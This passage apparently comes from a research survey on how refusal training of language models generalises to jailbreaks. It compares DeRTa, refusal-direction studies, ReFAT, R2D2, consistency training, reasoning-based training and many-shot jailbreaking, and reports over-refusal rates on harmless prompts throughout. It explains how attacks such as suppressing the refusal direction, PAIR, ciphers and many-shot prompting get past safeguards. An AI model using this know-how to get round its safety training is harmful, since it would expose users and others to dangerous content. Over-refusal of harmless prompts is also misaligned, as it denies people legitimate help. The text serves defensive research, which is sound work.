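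Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Mistral models on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones. They tested six kinds of attack and judged the replies by hand. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after ordinary refusal training and 8.8% after DeRTa. The average score on three helpfulness tests was nearly the same (81.9 and 81.4). DeRTa also reduced the average attack success rate on the official chat version of that model from 34.9% to 2.2%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 89.3 to about 87.

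The researchers then trained the 70-billion-parameter base model with each part of the loss separately. The table shows attack success rates.

| Training | Code completion | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Cipher | Text continuation | AutoDAN (evolved prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 95.0% | 74.0% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 88.0% | 78.0% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
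| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |
| Both parts | 21.5% | 24.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Placing a refusal after a harmful opening helped a lot against text continuation, but not against code completion or PAIR. Training the model to switch to a refusal at every position accounts for most of the improvement. In the code attack, the harmful request emerges only while the model is completing a program, so a model that can refuse only at the start is unlikely to catch it. DPO on the same harmful and safe replies reduced most attacks but not the code attack, which suggests that including harmful answers in training isn't enough.

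The main drawback was that DeRTa raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 18.8% to 64.0%, an increase the helpfulness tests didn't capture. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0% on the remaining examples, with an average attack success rate of 13.2%. The refusal rate on other harmless prompts is probably higher, since the training and test examples came from the same set. But the model was still much safer than after ordinary refusal training, so indiscriminate refusal can't easily explain the whole gain in safety.

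### A direction that predicts refusal

The other explanation concerns what happens before the model starts to reply. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and a direction in the space of these lists can correspond to a feature of the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified such a direction for refusal by taking the difference between two averages:

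$$r = \text{mean}\big(h(x) : x \text{ harmful}\big) - \text{mean}\big(h(x) : x \text{ harmless}\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$. How far a prompt's activation extends along $r$ gives a single number, the refusal signal, which is usually higher for harmful prompts.

That difference is only a correlation, so the researchers also tested whether the direction causes refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless instructions. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

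Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the harmfulness signal remained. *Minionese* also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. So a single direction can control a model's refusals well without being the whole mechanism.

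### Directions tied to particular jailbreaks

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions that safety training changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse several kinds of jailbreak. Half of the training data was harmless prompts from OR-Bench. The harmfulness score of the model's replies fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

For each layer, they fitted a linear function $Wx + b$ that predicts an activation after training from the activation $x$ before it. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so the singular value decomposition of $W - I$ gives the directions in which training changed the model most.

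One direction accounted for most of the change, and in later layers it predicted refusals accurately. It responded mainly to harmful subjects. Several smaller directions responded to features of the jailbreaks, such as the words "imagine" and "hypothetical", mentions of ChatGPT, or an instruction to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". The researchers identified these features by tracing each direction to the training tokens that contributed most to it. This evidence is mainly correlational.

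The evidence is stronger for the direction linked to "Sure, I'm happy to help", a phrase common in PAIR prompts. Suppressing that direction made the model stop refusing PAIR prompts, but it still refused other jailbreaks. Some of its learned protection therefore depended on a cue from one attack family.

Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training examples from each attack family. ReNeLLM prompts succeeded 61% of the time with no examples and never succeeded with ten. PAIR prompts were harder to block, succeeding 82% of the time with no examples, 75% with ten, 17% with 40 and 5% with 160. Jailbreaks rewritten without the most telling words still succeeded 42% of the time with 80 examples and 30% with 160.

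The researchers suggest that models may learn spurious correlations with jailbreak patterns during safety training. The PAIR intervention supports this, but the rewritten prompts are weaker evidence because rewriting changes more than the chosen words. The steady fall from 77% with no examples to 30% also shows that the model could learn to refuse many of these prompts.

### Training with the signal missing

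*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) argues that many jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal. In three chat models, four kinds of attack shifted the activations of harmful prompts roughly towards those of harmless ones. When the researchers reset the signal to its usual level for harmful prompts, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

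The reset is an intervention, but it doesn't fully establish that every attack succeeds by weakening the signal. Strengthening the signal can make a model refuse harmless instructions too, so it could block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. The result shows more clearly that a strong signal is enough to cause refusal.

Their training method, ReFAT, teaches the model to refuse even when this signal is missing. Write $H$ for the normal activations and $\tilde H$ for activations without the signal. With the earlier symbols for harmful and harmless rows, the loss is

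$$L = -p \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_h, \tilde H) - (1-p) \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_h, H) - \log \pi_\theta(y_a \mid x_b, H)$$

averaged over the data, where $p$ is the probability of hiding the signal on a harmful row. The method estimates the refusal direction again every four training steps, because the direction moves as the weights change. After training, the model runs normally.

The researchers used LoRA to train on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 XSTest examples. They compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table's first three result columns show attack success rates, including rates for attacks that suppress the signal directly.

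| Model and training | Optimised strings | PAIR | Signal suppressed | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | 65.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusals | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B, refusals | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% | 58.2 |
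| Mistral 7B, ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% | 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 52.0 |
| Gemma 7B, refusals | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% | 52.4 |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% | 52.4 |

Models trained with ReFAT were much more robust than models given ordinary refusal training on the same data, and they answered at least as many harmless XSTest prompts. This is the best evidence here that training can reduce a model's dependence on one signal without making it refuse many more harmless prompts. However, the test prompts were plainly worded, and the models had trained on other XSTest prompts, so these results are weak evidence about over-refusal of disguised harmless prompts.

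### What R2D2 does to the signal

R2D2, the adversarial training method introduced with HarmBench, searches for new attack strings during training. It keeps a pool of harmful prompts with such strings attached, repeatedly improves some of the strings against the current model, and trains on the results. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, used this loss:

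$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{toward}}$$

The first term trains the model on ordinary conversations, $L_{\text{away}}$ lowers the probability of harmful target tokens, and $L_{\text{toward}}$ raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The researchers followed a Mistral 7B base model through 500 training steps. They tested it with a fixed set of attack strings and with strings newly optimised against particular checkpoints. Three people also rated its replies to 60 harmless requests.

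| Training | Fixed strings succeed | New strings succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | At least partly helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, step 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| R2D2, step 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| R2D2, step 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary SFT, step 500 | 57.8% | – | 7.6% | 100% |

At step 50, the R2D2 model resisted every attack but gave no useful answers. As it became more helpful, the attacks started working again, and tests with fixed strings greatly underestimated this vulnerability. The SFT run had no refusal data, so the comparison shows little about how R2D2 differs from ordinary refusal training. Yu and colleagues also tested R2D2, on a Mistral chat model, and got a less extreme result. Optimised strings succeeded 22.7% of the time, and the model answered 80.0% of harmless XSTest prompts. ReFAT did better on both measures.

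Lan and colleagues then looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts. Up to step 100 it was in a late layer (23 or 24), but by step 250 it had moved to the earliest, layer 0. The candidate directions still varied almost entirely along one dimension, so the training hadn't built several independent refusal signals. A larger change in direction also didn't mean more robustness. The main directions rotated by up to 53° under SFT and 43° under R2D2, but R2D2 was more robust to the fixed strings.

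Those geometric results are correlations, but the researchers also tested interventions. At step 500, suppressing the best direction reduced the success rate of the fixed strings from 25.0% to 0.3%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 22.8% to 36.4% and lowered the share of replies that were at least partly helpful from 86.7% to 71.7%.

This is the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues found when they suppressed the refusal signal. The early-layer direction affects the model's behaviour, but it is probably a different kind of signal. The fixed strings may also be so fragile that many changes to the activations would break them. With only one model and one random seed, it is hard to know whether other models would change in the same way.

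### Do these explanations predict the effect of distance?

The position explanation concerns where in the reply training changes the model's behavior. It explains why a missed refusal is so serious, since an ordinary refusal-trained model rarely stops once it has started a harmful answer. It doesn't by itself predict weaker protection for prompts further from the training data, because a model's decision in the first few tokens could still generalize well to those prompts.

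It does suggest a way to reduce the effect of distance. Two prompts with very different disguises can lead to similar harmful answers, so a model that reacts to its own answer should depend less on the prompt's wording. DeRTa's results fit this idea well, because its 3,000 harmful training requests came from an existing dataset rather than from the six test attacks. But Yuan and colleagues didn't measure distance.

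Pan and colleagues' smaller directions explain the fall more plausibly than a single refusal direction does. If refusal depends partly on cues from the training jailbreaks, prompts with fewer of those cues will trigger it less reliably. A single direction that tracked harm perfectly would give just as strong a signal for an unfamiliar harmful prompt as for a familiar one, so it doesn't predict the fall. ReFAT's remaining failures also fit the explanation based on cues. Some of the strings that still worked pushed the model into Italian or slang, which is very different from the English instructions used as harmless examples to define the signal.

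The link to the distance results in *The Evaluation Game* is still indirect. A direct test would measure the refusal signal on prompts at increasing distances, before and after fine-tuning, then check whether restoring the signal also restores refusals. If distant prompts kept a strong signal but the model answered them anyway, this explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete. The experiments so far measured the signal only in chat replies, so they don't show whether it works the same way when a model issues a tool call.

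## Training for consistent answers and for reasoning

Ordinary refusal training gives a model fixed refusals to copy. DeRTa and ReFAT keep those refusals and change the conditions under which the model learns to produce them. Other methods change the target reply. Consistency training teaches the model to answer a disguised request with its own reply to the plain version. Reasoning-based training teaches it to explain why a request is harmful and then refuse.

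### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

A model that complies with a jailbreak can usually still give a safe reply to the plain request, and consistency training reuses that reply. Each training pair has a plain prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $\tilde x$, which puts the same request inside a jailbreak. Before training, the developer runs the model on $x$ and saves its reply $y$. The developer then trains the model to give $y$ in response to $\tilde x$. For example, if the model declines to write a fake testimonial, it learns to decline in the same words when a user asks for the testimonial as a film scene.

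*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss, which for a set of such pairs is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{(x,\tilde x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde x), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. This is the ordinary SFT loss with a different source for the target. The method's name is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), because Chua and colleagues first used it to reduce biases such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief.

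Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied consistency training to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They argue that stored refusals become less suitable for training over time, because a developer may change its rules on what to refuse and because copying an older model's replies may make a newer model less capable.

For training, they disguised HarmBench requests with role play, added text before and after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Gemma 3 on refusals from Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table's first two result columns show attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, and the last column covers WildJailbreak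 prompts that are disguised but harmless.

| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 88.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, old refusals | 3.9% | 18.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, BCT | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
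| Gemma 3 27B, old refusals | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, old refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Both methods blocked most attacks, and neither was clearly better. For each model, the method that blocked more attacks also refused more harmless prompts, so the methods may differ only in how they trade one against the other. BCT's best result was on the larger Gemma model, where it answered almost 20 percentage points more of the disguised harmless prompts than the other method and let through only 1 to 5 points more attacks. The harmless sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points on them mean little.

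The evidence for the staleness argument is mixed. Models scored lower on MMLU after training on old refusals than after BCT, by 1.6 points for both Gemma 3 models and 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the Gemini gap is within the margin of error. Much older targets did far more damage in the sycophancy experiments, where training on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%. Refusals from a model one generation old may be too recent to do much harm.

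Irpan and colleagues left harmless requests out of the jailbreak training pairs to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding harmless requests would reduce over-refusal, as it did with WildJailbreak. Consistency training would also make these examples easy to produce, because the model's answer to a plain harmless request could serve as the target for the disguised version.

They also tried activation consistency training, which trains the model's activations instead of its replies. It penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations on the plain one, at the tokens that both prompts share at the end. This method was much weaker against jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52.2% of ClearHarm attacks still worked, but the model answered 95.2% of the disguised harmless prompts.

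In a sycophancy experiment on the small Gemma 3 model, BCT moved the activations on paired prompts further apart, so the model had learned to give the same reply without processing the two prompts more similarly. If the same happens with jailbreaks, that is a reason to doubt that BCT teaches a model to recognize disguised harmful requests in general.

The test attacks included both jailbreaks from training and new ones, and Irpan and colleagues don't report the two groups separately. The results therefore show that the protection extends beyond the training pairs, but not how well the model resists new attack families.

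Consistency training also depends on the model already behaving well. If the model answers a plain harmful request, the method will train it to answer the disguised version too, which is why Irpan and colleagues filtered their pairs. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

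### Training on the model's own replies to jailbreaks

BCT fixes its target replies before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model write a new reply to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that reply token by token. For a reply $y$, the score at position $t$ is

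$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training lowers the average of these scores. Suppose the model opens its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the frozen copy gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.001 after the plain request, the score is about 6.4, and the update makes "Sure" much less likely. If the model instead opens with "Sorry", which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the copy gives 0.9, the score is about −1.1, and the update makes "Sorry" more likely.

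Unlike BCT, on-policy consistency training (OPCT) can correct the mistakes the model currently makes, including ones that appear only partway through training. But most of the correction probably still happens in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found that chat models tend to continue a harmful answer once it has started. The frozen copy is a chat model, so it may do little to correct the later parts of a harmful answer.

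Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a jailbroken version, and tested them on 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. Before training, the fixed test jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 4.1% of the time with BCT and at most 1.1% with OPCT. The difference between the two methods is too small to mean much.

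The researchers then ran a stronger, adaptive test, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model on 15 of the test requests. The attacker then had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 other requests. The table also shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper gives conflicting summaries of the adaptive results, and the figures here are from its most detailed breakdown.

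| Model | Adaptive attacks, original | Adaptive attacks, BCT | Adaptive attacks, OPCT | GPQA, original | GPQA, BCT | GPQA, OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |

On the two Qwen models, OPCT was clearly more robust than BCT with the same training requests and the same kind of attacker. The two methods tied on gpt-oss-20b, but BCT had damaged that model so badly that its score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. A model that can do so little is hard to jailbreak, so the tie is weak evidence about how the methods compare.

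This damage also makes the comparison less fair to BCT. Han and colleagues trained BCT with a learning rate ten times that of OPCT and made five to nine passes over the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one pass and tried several learning rates. A gentler BCT run would probably have kept more of the models' abilities, and it might have been more or less robust. OPCT also weakened some abilities, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on the maths problems, and Qwen3-4B's score on a test of instruction following fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

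The near-zero attack rates are good evidence of transfer to new requests. They also show some transfer to new wording, since the attacker could rewrite its prompts after each refusal. But all the fixed jailbreaks in training and testing used role play or an invented scenario, and the adaptive attacker started from examples in that style. The experiment did not test ciphers, optimised strings or changes of tense. A model that had learned to refuse anything inside a fictional scenario could have equally low attack rates, and the jailbreak test set had no harmless fiction to rule this out.

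### Reasoning about harm before answering

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as a way to train models to reason about safety rules before they reply. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the procedure:

- A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy. It writes out its reasoning $c$ and then a final reply $r$.
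- A reward model filters out poor examples.
- The developer removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes a model on what remains, with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(c, r \mid x)$. The model therefore has to recall the relevant rule by itself.
- Reinforcement learning often follows.

OpenAI trained a model on reasoning that the same model had written. Later projects often trained a weaker model on a stronger model's reasoning.

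Reasoning before answering could plausibly help with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Even if a request is disguised, the model can restate what the user is really asking for and base its refusal on that restatement. The refusal would then depend less on whether the original wording resembles the training data.

In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) first asked whether refusal-trained models already have the knowledge they need to refuse jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on 5,000 plain harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 helpful examples. The models refused almost all plain harmful requests but answered many disguised ones. The researchers then sampled up to 128 replies to each jailbreak and scored the best one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 70% with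 a single reply to 13% with the best of 128. The rate for requests in a cipher fell from 94.5% to 35%.

They conclude that the model has enough safety knowledge but that refusal training fails to bring it out consistently. The sampling results are fairly weak evidence for this. If a model randomly refused a jailbreak only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 128 independent replies would be $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. The results therefore don't separate knowledge that the model seldom uses from a small tendency to refuse odd prompts. Sampling 128 replies to disguised harmless requests would help separate them, because a model that recognised harm should refuse those requests much less often.

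Their training experiment is more informative. They gave GPT-4o harmful requests along with guidelines for reasoning step by step, reflecting on that reasoning, scoring the safety of each step, and basing the final reply on those scores. They kept the examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, then removed the guidelines from the prompts before fine-tuning. The base models, harmful requests and test attacks were the same as for ordinary refusal training. The table shows attack success rates, with one reply per prompt except where stated.

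| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, refusals, best of 128 | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 0% | 94.5% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 17.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
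| PAIR | 96.0% | 68.0% | 94.0% | – | 58.0% |

This is strong evidence of transfer to new attack families, because the harmful training requests were all plainly worded. The gains were uneven, though, and more than half of the PAIR attacks still worked on both models. Adding a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt cut PAIR's success to 14% and 4%, but the researchers chose the guideline after seeing which attacks worked, so those figures are weak evidence of how well it would stop new attacks.

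In a smaller run with 800 harmful requests, adding step-by-step reasoning alone barely changed the success rate of human-written jailbreaks (30.0%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary refusals). Adding reflection and safety scores lowered it to 11.0%, and requiring the model to base its final reply on the scores lowered it to 4.5%. Without that last requirement, the model sometimes gave its own reasoning the worst possible safety score and then answered the harmful request anyway. Against the cipher, reasoning alone lowered the success rate from 50.0% to 2.5%.

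Ordinary refusal training worked better on plain requests with the larger dataset than with the smaller one, but worse on human-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for the smaller model and from 55% to 70% for the larger. The reasoning-trained models didn't get worse on any of the attacks tested with both datasets.

These results don't establish whether the model already had the knowledge before this training. GPT-4o wrote both the reasoning and the plain refusals, and the reasoning contains far more information about why each request is harmful, so some of the improvement may come from learning that information. The main helpfulness tests covered coding, maths and tool use, so they would miss most refusals of harmless requests.

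The advantage was also smaller when the researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its developer had already trained for safety. Persuasion attacks succeeded 32% of the time before the reasoning training and 26% after it. On the same model, two methods that train internal representations lowered the rate further, to 2% with latent adversarial training and 4% with representation rerouting. Wang, Qin and colleagues used already released models for these two methods, so the training data differed and the methods can't be ranked in general from this comparison.

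*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on step-by-step explanations produces safer and more generally useful models than standard SFT. In the same paper, switching off neurons important for reasoning left existing refusal behaviour largely intact, which suggests that ordinary refusals don't depend much on reasoning.

### Three training objectives on the same data

In another comparison from 2026, researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) on 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety examples. They used plain SFT, SFT with reasoning from a stronger model, and ORPO, a preference-optimisation method that, unlike DPO, doesn't need a frozen reference model.

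Plain SFT left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role play and similar changes of framing, while both reasoning and ORPO reduced that vulnerability. Qwen resisted those attacks under all three objectives but remained vulnerable to encoded requests, such as text with the vowels removed. So reasoning data didn't reliably protect against encodings, even though it had almost eliminated the cipher attack in experiments by Wang, Qin and colleagues. Each class of attack had only 60 test prompts per model, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

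The researchers also looked for the components that produce refusals. In all three models, training on reasoning data produced a refusal direction noticeably different from the one that SFT and ORPO produced. The researchers link these internal differences to the attacks that worked, but this explanation is shaky because they trace Qwen's refusals mainly to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, yet attribute its pattern of vulnerabilities to the dominance of attention heads.

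They judged the objectives by three criteria: refusal shouldn't depend on a few fragile components, making the model safer shouldn't reduce its general ability, and small local edits should be able to correct safety behaviour. None of the objectives met all three.

This finding is less discouraging than it sounds. The first and third criteria conflict almost by definition, since a behaviour spread across many components is hard to correct by editing one of them. The researchers tested the second by pushing the finished models' activations towards refusal, so the test doesn't measure how much the training itself harmed performance on other tasks. Strong pushes reduced the Llama SFT model's MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to zero, but 35.5% was already close to the 25% expected from guessing. The results on particular attacks are more useful for choosing a training method than the overall result on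 the three criteria.

### Reasoning that doesn't change the decision

Models trained by deliberative alignment can still fail to use what they have learned. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate the reasoning of seven teacher models. They sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single reply was unsafe, more than half of the eight replies were safe. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than a single refusal among 128, because rare random refusals can't produce a safe majority.

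The unsafe replies tended to produce final-token activations closer to those of the original model, from before safety training. The researchers therefore chose, from each set of eight replies, the one whose activations were least like the original model's. On average across the model pairs, this reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, whereas choosing a reply at random made almost no difference. The reduction remained after reinforcement learning. So the reasoning training seems to have left some of the old behaviour in place, and which behaviour appears depends partly on chance.

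A stronger teacher didn't always produce a safer student. Weak teachers greatly reduced their students' general ability, and the largest student lost 48% to 57% of its performance after training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Longer reasoning may not involve much deliberation about whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight models that reason before answering. A simple classifier that used a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning could predict, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would refuse. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several final replies, the replies nearly always matched in whether they refused. When the reasoning switched between arguing for and against a refusal, 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant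 effect on the outcome.

An early decision can be fine, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless. But turning reasoning on reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal in none of the four models. Deciding early looks a lot like the problem with ordinary refusals, where the first few tokens determine the reply.

Ri and colleagues then applied six kinds of reasoning-based safety training to each model. Four fine-tune the model on written reasoning, and the other two (RAPO and STAIR) use preferences or reinforcement learning. The table shows results for two of the models on harmful prompts from difficult benchmarks and on harmless prompts.

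| Training | Qwen3-8B, harmful answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
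| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

Every method made Qwen safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B started out much safer, and several methods made it give harmful answers more often. After RAPO, it refused 67.5% of harmless prompts but only 56.0% of harmful ones, although the two sets weren't matched for difficulty.

The paper concludes that such training mostly moves models along the trade-off between the two errors. This may be too pessimistic for Qwen, which refused harmful prompts only 7 points more often than harmless ones before RAPO and 30 points more often afterwards. The model may have become better at recognising harm, but a general increase in refusals can also widen that gap.

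Ri and colleagues' results also don't show that reasoning is worse than ordinary refusal training, because they didn't train the same models on plain refusals. Wang, Qin and colleagues compared the two, and training on reasoning generalised much better. Both results could be true if training a model to write about harm improves its early decision, even when the reasoning it later writes does little to change that decision.

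*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that reasoning models can lose the protection they gained from safety training when the prompt template changes, whether they were trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. It attributes this partly to shortcuts based on formatting and particular words. A model can therefore overfit to the layout of its safety reasoning, much as it can overfit to the wording of requests in ordinary refusal data.

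## Longer conversations and other languages

Most refusal data pairs one short request with one refusal. In practice, the same harmful request can come at the end of a very long prompt, emerge gradually over a conversation, or be written in a language missing from the refusal data. A model that had learned to recognise harm should refuse in all these cases, because it still only has to write a text reply.

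### Many examples in one prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. After a list of English words with their French translations, a model will tend to translate the next English word. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many-shot jailbreaking exploits it. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes tests on Claude 2.0 with up to 256 invented exchanges. The model usually still refused after a handful of them, but beyond a certain number, harmful answers became steadily more common.

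The effect roughly follows a power law. If $n$ is the number of examples and $\text{NLL}(n)$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, then

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower NLL means the harmful answer is more likely. $C$ sets the level of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra examples lower the NLL, and $K$ is the value the NLL approaches in very long prompts. If $K$ is zero, plotting log NLL against log $n$ gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

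Ordinary safety training raised this line but barely changed its slope. Fine-tuning on safe replies to many-shot attacks did the same, and Anthropic concluded that this fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

For example, suppose $C$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.2, $K$ is zero, and the attack works once the NLL falls to 1. The attacker then needs $2^5$, or 32, examples. If training raises $C$ to 3, the attacker needs $3^5$, or 243. At 100 tokens per example, that is about 24,000 tokens, far too long for a typical model in early 2023. But by 2024 some models accepted 1,000,000 tokens. Only a slope of zero, or a high enough $K$, would stop the attack at every length.

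Harmless tasks followed the same kind of power law, so the attack probably relies on ordinary in-context learning. That makes it hard to fix, because developers want models to learn from examples. Larger models also gave harmful answers after fewer examples. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify prompts before they reach the model, one of which cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

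Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, explain the delay differently. They treat in-context learning as approximate Bayesian updating, in which each example is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. In the simplest case, the assistant in the text either complies with harmful requests or refuses them. After $n$ examples of compliance, the odds that it complies are

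$$\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{kn}$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of complying and refusing, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of one such example under each, and $k$ measures how much the model learns per example. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. Ten examples make compliance about as likely as refusal. If safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs 20. Training has made compliance a thousand times less likely at the start but only doubled the length of the attack.

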